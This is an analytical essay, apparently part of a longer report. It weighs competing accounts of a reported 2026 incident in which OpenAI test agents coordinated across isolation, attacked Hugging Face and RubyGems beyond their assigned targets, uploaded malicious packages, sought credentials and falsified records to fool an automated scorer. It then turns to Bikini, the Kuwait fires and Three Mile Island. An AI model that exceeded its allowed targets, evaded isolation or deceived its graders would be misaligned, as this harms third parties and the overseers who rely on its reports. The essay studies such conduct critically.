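Higgins explains the attack as a *misconfiguration*, a mistake in how people set up the test. This is at least partly right. The agents communicated through shared software that its makers had not designed to keep users apart, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off filters that would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack. For this to be reassuring, Higgins would need to show that an ordinary, affordable set-up would have prevented the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it would have, because the investigation did not cover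 the safeguards. OpenAI's earlier attempt at a fix counts against it. The company had found a related security problem on 5 July, paused some tests and replaced the shared software, but the agents were communicating again within about a day of the restart.

Higgins also writes that the agents coordinated "as they were instructed to do", which doesn't fit the evidence. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' original instructions allowed only one specified way of completing each task. However, a researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why these agents coordinated. In that case, the behaviour would be partly a result of OpenAI's training choices, though still not something the agents were instructed to do.

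*Misuse* would be the right word if a person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but the investigators found no sign of this. OpenAI asked the agents to break into software, but only the targets it had assigned. The Nation also mentions observers who worry that criminals could direct a similar swarm at a target such as a water plant. This is a fair argument about a future attack, and it doesn't depend on whether these agents were out of control.

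The term *rogue agents* can mean that the agents knowingly went beyond their task, which their written reasoning supports. It can also mean that they had lasting aims of their own and were working against humanity, but nobody has published evidence of that. The agents were trying to pass a test. They did falsify parts of their own records, but wherever their reasoning gave a purpose for this, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

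Investigators would need much more access to learn where the behaviour came from. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR would want, among other things, to run the models in similar situations and search the training data for earlier incidents. For this attack, investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

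The three names are more compatible than the people who use them suggest. In the laboratory accident, the fan was badly maintained and the virus was dangerous, and the broken fan was no evidence that the virus was harmless. Most forecasts of an AI catastrophe assume that people will make mistakes in restricting capable systems, so a misconfiguration counts against such a forecast only if people can easily avoid the next one.

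AI companies also choose their words. According to The Nation, OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had also reached RubyGems, a widely used code repository, but called their activity there "benign". The researchers who uncovered the incident said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials. The word "benign" deserves no more trust than "rogue" until outsiders have checked both descriptions against the packages and the agents' transcripts.

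### Halfway to what?

Cotra's "more than 50% of the way" places the attack between earlier cheating and a takeover, but the figure depends heavily on the scale used. Suppose that a takeover would need a million agents working together (an invented number). A group of 1,200 is about 0.1 per cent of the way there by simple counting, but just over halfway if every tenfold increase counts as an equal step. This example covers only the number of agents, while Cotra also considered their ambition, cooperation and deceptiveness. Nobody knows which scale is right, or whether the remaining steps are harder than those already taken. Cotra was describing how the incident felt to her, not estimating a 50 per cent chance of a takeover.

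Part of the increase in scale she describes over six months may also reflect how many agents OpenAI was running, not a change in what each agent was inclined to do. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and gave some of them enough resources to work for days. Her comparison would be fair if older models, run in the same numbers on the same impossible tasks, did not organize themselves this way. That experiment seems feasible, but no one has reported running it.

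Some reassuring comparisons are no better. Pueyo remarks that the agents didn't kill anybody, but that is evidence only against a forecast that systems of this ability would kill people, which few if any pessimists had made. He also argues that a really capable system would have solved the problems, which assumes they were soluble. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible in the intended way, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. This greatly weakens his argument. It also makes the cheating somewhat less alarming, since a test with fewer impossible tasks might have given far fewer agents a reason to cheat.

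Higgins compares the facts mainly with the most extreme claims about them, such as a blog post in which the agents founded several "civilizations". Correcting these claims is fair because they reached many readers, but it does not refute Cotra, whose argument concerns agents that work together and hide what they are doing. Likewise, an alarmed writer who answered only the sceptics who called the whole affair a publicity stunt would not have refuted the other sceptics.

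### Stretching and shrinking a forecast

Pueyo wrote that the attack was exactly what the pessimists had predicted. An event supports a forecast only to the extent that the forecast came first and was specific enough to be proved wrong. Pessimists had written for years about AI systems escaping from confinement to pursue narrow goals, so Pueyo is partly right. But Cotra, a leading pessimist, had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately and gone looking for answers. The group's size, organization and motive all surprised her. Pueyo's claim stretches the forecast to cover details that even she had not foreseen.

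Pessimists can also change their forecasts to fit a disaster. Those who once expected no public failure before the catastrophic one, and who now cite the attack as confirmation, are dropping that prediction after the fact, unless their old articles and posts show that they had dropped it before July 2026.

Sceptics can shrink their claims in the same way. A sceptic who said in 2025 that AI agents could not organize a real attack without human direction might now say only that they could not exterminate humanity. The second claim may well be true, but the attack showed that the first was false, and the sceptic should say so. Sceptics who always expected such attacks and doubted only extinction have nothing to retract.

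Delangue's near-zero estimate shows why we can't judge whether someone is being evasive from the number alone. Suppose a person thought there was a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI would cause extinction, and that an attack like this was ten times as likely if AI would cause extinction as if it wouldn't. After the attack, their estimate should rise to about 1 in 10,000, which most people would still call near zero. (These figures are invented, not Delangue's.) Delangue could therefore have learned a great deal from the attack on his own company without changing how he described the risk. To judge whether he responded reasonably, we would need to know how likely he had thought such an attack was, which we can't work out from his near-zero estimate.

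Cotra's forecast of a hidden operation is easier to check because it has a date. She made it at the end of August 2026, and it implies that agents should be capable of running such an operation by about March 2027. If there is no sign of one by then, she could say that she was wrong only about the timing, that companies improved their security in response to the warning, or that an operation exists and nobody has found it. Any of these could be true, but the last would be the hardest to check because a well-hidden operation would look the same from outside as no operation. Controlled tests would be better evidence, since researchers can set up a mock company and see whether agents manage to hide in it.

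### Questioning motives

The marketing argument dismisses warnings about AI as a way to sell it. It has some basis in this case. Higgins reports that an OpenAI employee told a security conference in August that the incident was a "watershed moment for computer security", and a company that sells AI might like customers to hear that its models are formidable. If OpenAI would describe its models as dangerous whether or not they were, the description has a likelihood ratio of 1 and we should ignore it, but we should not treat OpenAI's motive to exaggerate the danger as evidence that the danger is absent.

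The accusation would be fair against the whole account of the attack only if the main facts depended on OpenAI's word, and they do so only in part. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, chose the dates and could redact the report, but Hugging Face was the victim and published its own timeline. The investigators took no payment, although they accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They also disclosed a pressure to write a milder report, because a harsh one might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and they say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

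Some sceptics claim that every warning is advertising. The Nation replies that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who warned of extinction as he resigned from the AI company Anthropic, was hardly promoting his former employer. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that Coxon was right, because people can sincerely believe false things, and someone who leaves a company may have other reasons to criticize it.

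Alarmed writers could use the same kind of argument against Delangue, whose company shares AI models and might suffer if governments restricted them. Anyone who thinks this is an unfair reason to dismiss his estimate should be equally reluctant to dismiss Cotra's because she works for an organization that tests AI for dangers. In both cases, the person's interest is a reason to check their evidence more carefully, or to give their opinion less weight if they offer no evidence.

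Motives would matter less if investigators had better access. A commenter on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticized OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted AI companies to give investigators the same kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes, and suggested that the law might have to require this after serious incidents. Investigators with that access could report whether the safeguards had been adequate, the fact Higgins and Cotra most need to settle their disagreement about what went wrong in July.

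## When the event is smaller than predicted: Bikini in 1946 and Kuwait in 1991

We can't easily say whether the attack on Hugging Face was larger or smaller than people had forecast, because few had written down what they expected. The records are better for two older events, the American atomic tests at Bikini in 1946 and the oil fires in Kuwait in 1991. Experts made public forecasts before both, some of them terrifying. Both events fell short of what many people had expected, which made the danger look exaggerated. Whether it had been exaggerated depends on whose forecast we compare with the event.

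### What people expected at Bikini

In 1946 the US Army and Navy prepared to explode atomic bombs among a fleet of surplus and captured warships in the lagoon of Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands. According to the National Security Archive (2016), Army Air Force leaders thought the bomb had made navies outdated, while Navy leaders believed ships could adapt and wanted to measure the damage. They planned to explode the first bomb, Able, in the air and the second, Baker, underwater.

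*Breath-Holding Before a Blast* (1946), a Newsweek article, reported fears before the first Bikini test. One man thought the bomb would destroy gravity, and thousands in Los Angeles planned to spend the day in the mountains in case of a tidal wave. Some warnings came from scientists. H. S. Uhler, a retired Yale physics professor, feared that the underwater bomb would crack the ocean floor, let water reach molten rock and raise waves a mile high. In France, according to Time magazine, the scientist Robert Esnault-Pelterie warned of a fatal chain reaction, and Paris headlines announced that the world would blow up the next day.

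The people running the tests expected much less. Mitchel (1946), who worked on the press staff, recalls in *Operation Crossroads* that Vice Admiral William Blandy, who commanded the tests, cautioned observers not to overestimate the results. Blandy had the ships anchored in a pattern that would produce every degree of damage, from the greatest to almost none, so some were supposed to survive. But Newsweek reported that he also promised winds of 1,000 miles an hour over a short range, heat that might vaporize steel plate, and enough radioactivity to make ships uninhabitable for two or three days.

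The Federation of American Scientists, which represented many scientists from the laboratory that built the bomb, opposed the tests and warned people not to judge the bomb by the number of ships it sank. The Federation expected total destruction only within about one square mile, so it thought perhaps only one or two ships would sink. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's former director, told President Truman that the tests addressed a "trivial" problem, because atomic bombs were overwhelmingly effective against cities.

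### What the first bomb did

On 1 July 1946 a bomber dropped the Able bomb, which missed the battleship *Nevada* by 1,500 to 2,000 feet. It sank two transports, two destroyers and a Japanese cruiser, and damaged nearly every other ship within three-quarters of a mile. Its cloud rose to about 35,000 feet, not the predicted 60,000, according to Time. Simon Alexandrov, one of two Soviet observers, pointed at the cloud and said, "Not so much." He was in charge of uranium for the Soviet atomic project, so he had a reason to sound unimpressed. He told an American scientist that the test was meant to frighten the Soviets and that they were not afraid.

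Most of the reporters watched from a ship at least 18 miles away. From there, as Mitchel explains, they could do little more than describe the cloud and list the ships officials said had sunk. Some experienced correspondents told their editors to wait. Others hurried to be first and sent disappointed stories. Two radio correspondents 240 miles away wrongly reported that the bomb had gone off about a mile and a half too high, which made the bomb seem a failure. When reporters toured the fleet the next day, they saw wrecked decks and superstructures on ships that were still afloat, but many who had written disappointed stories did not correct them.

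An evaluation board under the physicist Karl Compton reported to the president within two weeks. According to *Operation Crossroads*, a collection of contemporary newspaper articles, the board found that the bomb had behaved about as expected and had damaged more ships than any previous single explosion. A second board, headed by Senator Carl Hatch, pointed out that the disappointed observers had watched from a "conservatively safe distance".

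The Federation had expected the Able bomb to sink perhaps one or two ships, but it sank five. The reporters were disappointed because they compared the damage with their own expectations instead, which no expert responsible for the tests had encouraged, except perhaps Blandy with his remark about vaporized steel.

People also argued about whether the test had been fair. The Spectator's *The Cloud over Bikini* (1946) mentions the excuse that the fleet had been too spread out. *Behind the “Experiment” at Bikini* (Davis, 1946), an article in a socialist newspaper, called the experiment "a phony from the start", partly because the Navy chose where to put the ships. But the Navy had crowded 73 vessels into a space where, according to Time, it would normally anchor 14. That exposed more ships than usual, so the layout probably made the damage look worse.

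Davis's complaint about how Navy officers described the results is better supported. Colonel Herbert Gee, an Army engineer who watched the test, wrote that they emphasized the ships still floating so much that they seemed to be "grasping at straws". Gee was not neutral either, since the Army and Navy were rivals. But a count of floating ships does leave out the crews they would have carried. In a secret message, the Compton board concluded that all ships within a mile would have been out of action because radiation would have killed their crews.

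### The second bomb

Baker exploded under water on 25 July. It threw up about a million tons of water in a column more than a mile high, and nine ships eventually sank. The falling water and the waves covered many of the others with radioactive material. Four days later, inspectors still could not safely spend any useful length of time at the centre of the fleet. Sailors tried to clean the ships, and many people were exposed to radiation before Stafford Warren, the radiation safety adviser, persuaded a reluctant Blandy to stop the work on 10 August.

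Experts had foreseen the contamination. One scientist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the bomb, had predicted that the water near a surface explosion would be a "witch's brew", and others had advised against an underwater test. The National Security Archive notes that the intensity of the radioactivity still came as a surprise. The official forecast was too reassuring on this one point, since Blandy's estimate of two or three days was far too short for many of these ships. Later studies suggested that Warren had overstated the danger, though the instruments of the time were also poor.

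Baker got less attention than Able. About half as many correspondents covered it, and few Americans listened to the broadcast. Mitchel finds this odd, because nearly all the predictions of catastrophe had been about Baker, the underwater explosion. People who stopped worrying after Able therefore did so before the test that most of the warnings were about. Those warnings proved wrong, since the ocean floor did not crack and no giant wave reached California. But Baker's most serious damage was invisible, and the near-miss experiments suggest that people respond mainly to harm they can see or imagine.

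### Whether the tests reassured the public

Several writers thought Bikini had made people complacent. William Laurence, a science reporter for the New York Times, considered the change in public attitudes more important than the damage to the ships, and called the tests "a tragedy of errors" in a passage that Davis quotes. Mitchel complained that the public now saw the bomb as a practical joke, like an exploding cigar. American Heritage's *Big Bang at Bikini* (1996) described "a strange sense of relief".

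These are the impressions of journalists and a press officer. Eberhart (1947) provides better evidence from opinion surveys conducted in June 1946, before the tests, and in August, after them. Many people were surprised that the bombs had not destroyed more ships. But they still believed that the atomic bomb was unlike any other weapon, and only about 1 per cent said that people had exaggerated its danger.

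Half of those surveyed said they were not at all worried about the bomb, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Bikini seems to have had little to do with this apparent complacency. Only one in seven of the unworried argued that the bomb posed no threat to them or their country. Most of the others said that worrying would not help, that they were too busy, or that the bomb was the government's problem. Some took comfort in its power, because they thought no government would dare to start a war in which someone might use it.

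The surveys don't rule out that Bikini affected how much people worried. Eberhart gives a single figure for worry, not separate ones for June and August, and some people may have thought the danger exaggerated without saying so. But the surveys count against the claim that Bikini changed what most Americans believed about the bomb's power. Americans had known for a year what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the survival of some anchored ships gave them little reason to think it less powerful. Laurence and Mitchel may have mistaken disappointment expressed in newspapers for a change of mind among readers.

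### The forecast for Kuwait

The forecast for Kuwait grew out of the theory of *nuclear winter*. Discover (1992), a science magazine, traces the theory to work in 1982 by the planetary scientist Carl Sagan and the atmospheric scientists Richard Turco and Paul Crutzen. In this theory, a nuclear war would set cities and forests on fire. Sunlight would heat the black smoke, which would warm the air around it and rise, a process called *self-lofting*. If the smoke reached the stratosphere, eight to ten miles up and above the rain clouds, it could stay for months and spread around the planet. The interiors of continents might cool by as much as 70°F (39°C), and more people might die from the effects on weather and ecosystems than from the explosions and radioactivity.

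In January 1991 Iraq was occupying Kuwait and had threatened to burn Kuwaiti oil wells. On 22 January, when the first wells caught fire, Sagan went on the television programme *Nightline* and compared the likely effects to those of Tambora, an Indonesian volcano that erupted in 1815 and caused the "year without a summer" in 1816, when crops failed in North America and western Europe. "We think the net effects will be very similar," he said. He thought such effects were "in the cards" for South Asia and possible for much of the Northern Hemisphere.

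Eight days later, *A Weapon Beyond Control*, an article in the Los Angeles Times, presented Sagan's case with several qualifications. It explained that Tambora had put a very large quantity of transparent particles into the stratosphere, whereas the Kuwaiti fires would produce much less smoke, which would be much darker and at a lower altitude. The comparison was mainly about how much sunlight would get through, which the calculations put at about the same in both cases. The article also said "we cannot be certain" of this much cooling, but it described the danger to the food of hundreds of millions of people as likely enough to affect both sides' war plans.

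The qualifications appeared before anyone knew how the fires would turn out, so Sagan did not invent them to excuse a failure. They make the article easier to defend as advice, since even a small chance of famine was worth mentioning to generals. But neither version gave a probability, so nobody can say exactly how wrong Sagan was. Television viewers did not hear the qualifications, and Turco later complained that on television "all the contingencies get dropped out".

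Turco's figures were less alarming than the comparison with Tambora. He calculated that the Middle East might cool by 5°F (3°C) on average, and that a layer of smoke too thin to notice might spread over the Northern Hemisphere. The main worry was the monsoon. Every summer the Tibetan plateau heats up and the air above it rises, drawing in moist ocean air that brings rain to much of Asia. If smoke cooled the plateau by even a couple of degrees, the rains might fail.

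Other scientists disagreed before the outcome was known. British and German teams predicted local cooling with no effect on the monsoon. Richard Small, an atmospheric scientist at a Californian research company, expected less smoke, most of it rising only two miles. Michael MacCracken of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory compared the worst plausible cloud to a bad day at Los Angeles airport, according to *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, a 1991 news item in the journal *Science*.

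### What the smoke did

The cooling was severe but local. Temperatures in Kuwait were sometimes 20°F (11°C) below normal, and Bahrain, 150 miles away, had its coldest May on record. The monsoon did not fail. Most of the smoke rose about two miles, as Small had predicted, and some reached four miles. The fires were still a disaster for Kuwait, where public health experts estimated that polluted air would kill 1,000 people within a year.

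Whether the smoke affected the monsoon is less certain. Rainfall in part of India was 60 per cent below normal, and a simulation run after the event by Thomas Sullivan, a meteorologist at Livermore, suggested that the smoke might have made the rain fall farther south. Sullivan said only that the matter deserved more investigation. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in June and the arrival of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, made the effects of the fires even harder to isolate.

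The people who had been reassuring made mistakes too. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘Nuclear Winter’ Fears Unfounded*, published a week before the first wells burned, Basil Butler of British Petroleum mentioned evidence of explosives on as many as 200 wells and thought Iraq probably could not destroy them all. About 650 wells burned. In the same article, the engineer Larry Flak expected firefighters to control most blowouts within six to ten months of entering the country. He was about right, because they put out the last fire on 6 November, roughly eight months after the war ended. Some early estimates had been as long as three years.

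Sagan's forecast was wrong mainly about what the smoke would be like and how long it would stay in the air. Too few fires can't explain the error, because far more wells caught fire than the 363 productive wells given in the newspaper article. Some wells gave off white smoke, perhaps because it contained salt or water vapour, and overall the soot was about half as dark as expected. Its particles also mixed with water, although researchers had assumed they would repel it, so rain probably removed them sooner.

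These errors multiply. While the fires burn steadily, the amount of smoke in the air is roughly the amount produced each day times the number of days it stays up. If smoke is half as dark as expected and stays up for five days instead of ten (both durations are invented), it absorbs about a quarter as much sunlight. Paler smoke also heats up less, so it rises less and stays among the clouds, where rain can remove it.

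### What the fires could test

Discover reports that the fires produced less than 1 per cent of the smoke expected from a full-scale nuclear war. Turco therefore called comparisons with nuclear winter "irrelevant". He was right that a mild result in Kuwait did not show that the effects of a nuclear war would be mild. But he had used the methods of nuclear winter research to forecast the effects of the Kuwait fires. If a failed monsoon would have supported those methods, the fact that the monsoon did not fail must count against them to some extent.

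The Kuwait fires tested assumptions about how much smoke a fire produces, how dark the smoke is, how far it rises on its own and how quickly water removes it. Some of the earlier figures had come from small experimental fires. Nuclear winter researchers had assumed that 75 to 90 per cent of the smoke from a war would stay in the atmosphere after the first dirty rain, and the Kuwaiti particles gave them a reason to lower that figure. But burning oil wells and burning cities consume different material, so researchers could not simply put the Kuwaiti figures into the old models.

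A large correction to one of these figures can still leave a prediction of nuclear winter. The share of sunlight that passes through smoke is roughly e^(−d), where d measures how much light-absorbing smoke is overhead. The table starts from an invented value of d = 3 for a nuclear war and assumes the smoke always covers the same area.

| Smoke overhead | d | Sunlight that gets through |
|---|---|---|
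| Nuclear war, original assumptions | 3 | 5% |
| Nuclear war, smoke absorbs half as much | 1.5 | 22% |
| Nuclear war, smoke absorbs one-thirtieth as much | 0.1 | 90% |
| One-hundredth of the original smoke | 0.03 | 97% |

Halving the absorption would still leave the ground very dark, but reducing it to one-thirtieth would remove most of the darkening. The last row shows why a fire with a hundredth of the smoke can darken the ground very little even if every assumption about nuclear war is correct.

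The Kuwait fires could not test how long smoke lasts in the stratosphere, because most of their smoke never came close to it. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because the theory of nuclear winter depends on smoke staying above the rain for months. An opponent could reply that the smoke staying low is itself evidence against the theory. That is partly fair, but a bigger, hotter fire with darker smoke might lift its smoke much higher.

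### Nuclear winter after Kuwait

Wildfires later provided a better test. In 2017, fires in western Canada sent smoke into the stratosphere, where satellites detected it for more than eight months. Yu and colleagues (2019) found in *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere to form a persistent plume* that sunlight had heated the smoke and lifted it from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months. This is strong evidence that this self-lofting works at heights the Kuwaiti smoke did not reach. But the smoke disappeared faster than a standard model predicted, because chemical reactions destroyed some of its organic material. Only about 2 per cent of the smoke was black carbon, the dark part of soot, and smoke from burning cities might contain a much larger share.

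Newer climate models also support the later steps of the theory. *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007) found that if a war put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, the world would cool by 7 to 8°C on average for years and still be 4°C cooler after a decade. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that more than 5 billion people could die of famine after a war between the United States and Russia. That is more than half of humanity but not extinction, and the estimate leaves open whether the survivors could recover.

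The main dispute is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and concluded that too little soot would get there to cool the world significantly. Robock and other supporters of the nuclear winter theory objected that the simulated area contained too little fuel to produce a firestorm. Both sides could be right about their own cases, since a dense city centre and a thinly built suburb would burn differently. In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the US National Academies examined the whole sequence, from the weapons and fires to the climate and food supplies, and found major uncertainties in it.

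The Canadian smoke therefore strengthens the claim that soot can rise and persist, which people overlook when they dismiss nuclear winter because of Kuwait. But the smoke isn't conclusive evidence for nuclear winter, because it doesn't resolve the dispute about fuel or show how much soot burning cities would produce.

### What a let-down can refute

A forecast contains several claims, and an event that is smaller than predicted may refute the version the public heard, one number in the experts' calculations, or the central claim.

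| | Version the public heard | Numbers in the calculations | Central claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bikini | The bomb might destroy the world: refuted | The cloud was lower than predicted and the contamination worse | One bomb can destroy a city: not tested, but already shown in Japan |
| Kuwait | The fires would resemble Tambora: refuted | The smoke was paler and probably washed out sooner | Enough soot in the stratosphere would cool the world: hardly tested |

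The two cases differ in who was responsible for the prediction the public heard. Blandy and the Federation never said that the ocean might explode, so its survival was no reason to trust them less. Sagan made the comparison with Tambora himself, on national television. To use invented figures, suppose a viewer had thought Sagan's public forecasts equally likely to be reliable (right 80 per cent of the time) or unreliable (right 30 per cent of the time). After this failure, the viewer should put the chance that they were reliable at about 22 per cent. This loss of trust in Sagan is a good reason to want other scientists' evidence on nuclear winter, but it doesn't justify ignoring that evidence once they have provided it.

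As with the defences on Tetlock's list, a forecaster who says that the central claim survived is more convincing if they drew the distinction beforehand, as the Federation did when it warned people not to count sunken ships. Enough corrections to the numbers can also undermine the central claim. If researchers keep finding that fires produce less soot, or that less of it reaches the stratosphere, it could turn out that no plausible war would produce enough soot to cool the world, even if it remains true that enough soot would.

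Turco defended climate modelling by pointing to the ozone layer. He said that 1970s simulations of its destruction were wildly inaccurate but that the basic principle was right. Scientists could test that principle by measuring the ozone layer, but they cannot measure the smoke from a full-scale nuclear war unless one happens. Research on nuclear winter will therefore continue to depend on models and on smaller fires.

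## Whether accidents and false alarms change belief and policy

The Bikini tests sank warships and contaminated a lagoon but hardly changed what most Americans believed about the atomic bomb. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did far less damage yet changed public opinion much more. The size of a disaster is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on opinion, and its effect on policy is even harder to establish.

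### Opinion before and after Three Mile Island

*The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that people living near the Three Mile Island reactor received an average radiation dose of 1.7 millirem. That is less than a person normally receives from natural sources in two days. Nobody died, and an independent review found no convincing evidence of extra cancer in the area over the next six years, according to *Nuclear Power Coverage Focused Morbidly on Risk* in the Los Angeles Times.

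*Nuclear Power and the Public* (Rankin, Melber and colleagues, 1981) compared polls by Cambridge Reports and Louis Harris, which had been asking Americans for years whether they favoured building more nuclear plants. Just before the accident, Cambridge found 50 per cent in favour and 32 per cent opposed. About two months afterwards, it found 39 per cent in favour and 44 per cent opposed. Some of this shift soon reversed, but the averages for the years before and after the accident show that much of it lasted until at least the middle of 1981.

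| | Favour, before | Favour, after | Oppose, before | Oppose, after | Unsure, before | Unsure, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 51.3% | 44.7% | 29.8% | 39.6% | 19.2% | 15.9% |
| Harris | 56.5% | 49.1% | 26.2% | 41.8% | 17.3% | 9.3% |

Opposition rose by more than support fell, because the share of people who were unsure also fell. Women's attitudes changed much more than men's. Two years later, men had almost returned to their earlier views, but women had not.

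Resources for the Future, a research institute, reviewed more than 40 polls from the months after the accident and found that only 15 to 20 per cent of people wanted to shut every nuclear plant permanently. In 1980, voters in Maine, Missouri and South Dakota rejected proposals to severely restrict nuclear power, while Oregon's voters passed one.

The shift was also unsteady. In the Harris polls, supporters of new plants led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident. The lead fell to 1 point just after it and recovered to 19 by August. Opponents briefly took the lead in November, after a presidential commission published its report on the accident in October. By January 1980 supporters were ahead again, by 12 points. Depending on the month, someone who relied on a single poll would have concluded that the accident was nearly forgotten or that it had turned the country against nuclear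 power.

Part of the change may have begun before the accident. Resources for the Future thinks opposition was already rising in the preceding months, but Rankin and colleagues found no significant trend over the four years before the accident. These findings are compatible, since a rise over a few months might not show up in a four-year trend. But the rise could explain only a small part of the shift, because Cambridge's figures just before the accident were within about two points of their four-year averages.

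Attitudes to a nuclear plant in people's own community had changed before the accident at Three Mile Island. In October 1978, a Harris poll found 56 per cent opposed to one and 35 per cent in favour, and a similar poll shortly after the accident found almost the same result. A researcher who asked only this question could have concluded that the accident had no effect.

Opinion kept changing long after the accident. *Chernobyl. Fukushima. Indian Point?* (Boscarino, 2016) reports that a clear majority of Americans did not oppose new plants until the early 1980s. Support recovered to 56 per cent by 2006, although nothing had erased the memory of the accident. In a survey of 2,544 American adults, Boscarino also tested whether reminders of past accidents make people more hostile to nuclear power. For most groups they did not, and Republicans who read about the accidents were significantly more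 likely to support it. A reminder is much weaker than news of a fresh accident, so this doesn't show that the accidents themselves had no effect.

### Why Americans stopped building reactors

Forty per cent of all reactor cancellations in the United States between 1960 and 2010 came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island (Hultman and Koomey 2013), although people often blame the accident for ending the growth of nuclear power there. Koomey and Hultman (2011) note that utilities placed their last order for a reactor in 1978, the year before the accident, and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

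They think economic causes mattered more. Demand for electricity grew by about 7 per cent a year until the early 1970s, and then by about 3 per cent. Utilities usually want 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than peak demand requires, but from 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30 per cent more. Interest rates also reached about 20 per cent soon after the accident, which was ruinous for plants that took years to build on borrowed money. France, Germany and Britain also had delays and rising costs, without an accident like this one.

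Poberejsky and Gex reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They used *synthetic control*, a method that combines other countries so that their past record matches that of the United States. The combination's growth after 1979 serves as an estimate of what would have happened without the accident. By this estimate, the United States would now have about 200 more reactors. They also reply that between 1980 and 1984 utilities cancelled 32 reactors already under construction, compared with three before the accident.

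The method is reasonable, but it counts everything that affected the United States and not the other countries after 1979 as an effect of the accident. That could include the overcapacity and a 1978 law that exposed American utilities to competition. Some of the paper's other estimates are also hard to believe. One is that nuclear power could have supplied 94 per cent of American electricity, a larger share than even France has reached.

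Reactor orders dried up before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident did not cause the decline. It may still have prevented a recovery, and it probably contributed to the cancellation of half-built plants, because new safety rules made them slower and more expensive to finish. Its effect on regulation is much clearer than its effect on the number of reactors. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes more rules and stricter enforcement, until Congress pushed back in the 1990s. Utilities also founded an institute in 1979 to inspect one another's plants.

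### How an accident without deaths can alarm a country

The psychologist Paul Slovic explained such reactions in *Perception of Risk* (1987) by an accident's *signal value*, or what it seems to reveal about future accidents. A train crash that kills many people has little signal value, because people know that trains sometimes crash. A small accident at a reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory can have high signal value, because people don't understand these systems well and may take it as a sign that something much worse is possible.

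Signal value resembles the likelihood ratio. Someone who already knows how often trains crash learns almost nothing from one more crash, however many people it kills. Three Mile Island killed nobody, but anyone who had believed the nuclear industry's assurances that such an accident couldn't happen should have learned a lot from it. A strong reaction to an accident with few casualties can therefore be reasonable.

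The polls only partly support this explanation. In surveys taken soon after the accident, between 50 and 75 per cent of people rejected the idea that it was a freak event, which is consistent with the explanation. But when Harris asked how safe nuclear plants were, 30 per cent answered "not so safe", only 2 points more than six months earlier. If many people had taken the accident as a sign of worse to come, that figure should have risen further. Perhaps some who had always thought the plants somewhat dangerous now cared more about the danger.

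Slovic's theory concerns what an accident means to the people who hear about it. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how the news reaches them. Scientists, journalists, campaigners, officials and friends each select some facts about an event, interpret them and pass them on. Each can make the danger seem greater (*amplification*) or smaller (*attenuation*). People then act on what they have heard, and their actions have further consequences. After Three Mile Island, these included stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors around the world, and perhaps more worry about chemical plants and genetic engineering.

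Journalists played a large part in this case. According to the Los Angeles Times, a government task force called their coverage of radiation "abysmally inadequate" because they printed figures without the background readers needed to interpret them. Timing also mattered, because *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to cover it up, had reached cinemas 12 days before the accident.

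People can also amplify a risk without journalists. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment in which a message about a controversial topic became more alarming as it passed from person to person. Attenuation, where people underreact to a risk, is just as common. Kasperson and colleagues give the examples of smoking and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, both of which harm many people without alarming them much.

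One objection to the theory is that it is unclear what people amplify. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* raises the question of whether it is the news about a risk or the risk itself. Kasperson and colleagues blur this on purpose, because they reject the distinction between a "true" risk and a socially distorted one. But anyone who wants to know whether the public overreacted needs that distinction. The theory is therefore more useful for describing how concern spreads than for testing whether it is justified.

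A long dispute may change opinion more than a single accident does. Rogers (1997), in *The Dynamics of Risk Perception*, argues that people who live far from a hazardous plant usually hear of it only when something goes wrong, whereas its neighbours also experience the uneventful days. He interviewed residents of two Texas towns in 1992 and again in 1993. Between the interviews, a chemical plant caught fire in one town, while the other was arguing over a proposed waste incinerator. Rogers expected the argument to change perceptions more than the fire, because people would keep hearing about it, and he concluded that social processes matter at least as much as a hazard's physical features. If this is right, the months of hearings and reports that follow an accident may matter as much as the accident itself.

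### False alarms and the "cry wolf" effect

A false alarm might make people ignore the next warning. In laboratory experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers that they would receive an electric shock and then cancelled it. When he threatened them again, signs of fear such as a faster heartbeat were weaker than the first time. This is good evidence that a false alarm can reduce fear of the next threat, but it doesn't show what people would do if they could protect themselves.

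Tornado warnings provide a more realistic test, since about three in four in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm rates. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29 per cent more people and injure 14 to 32 per cent more in an area where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

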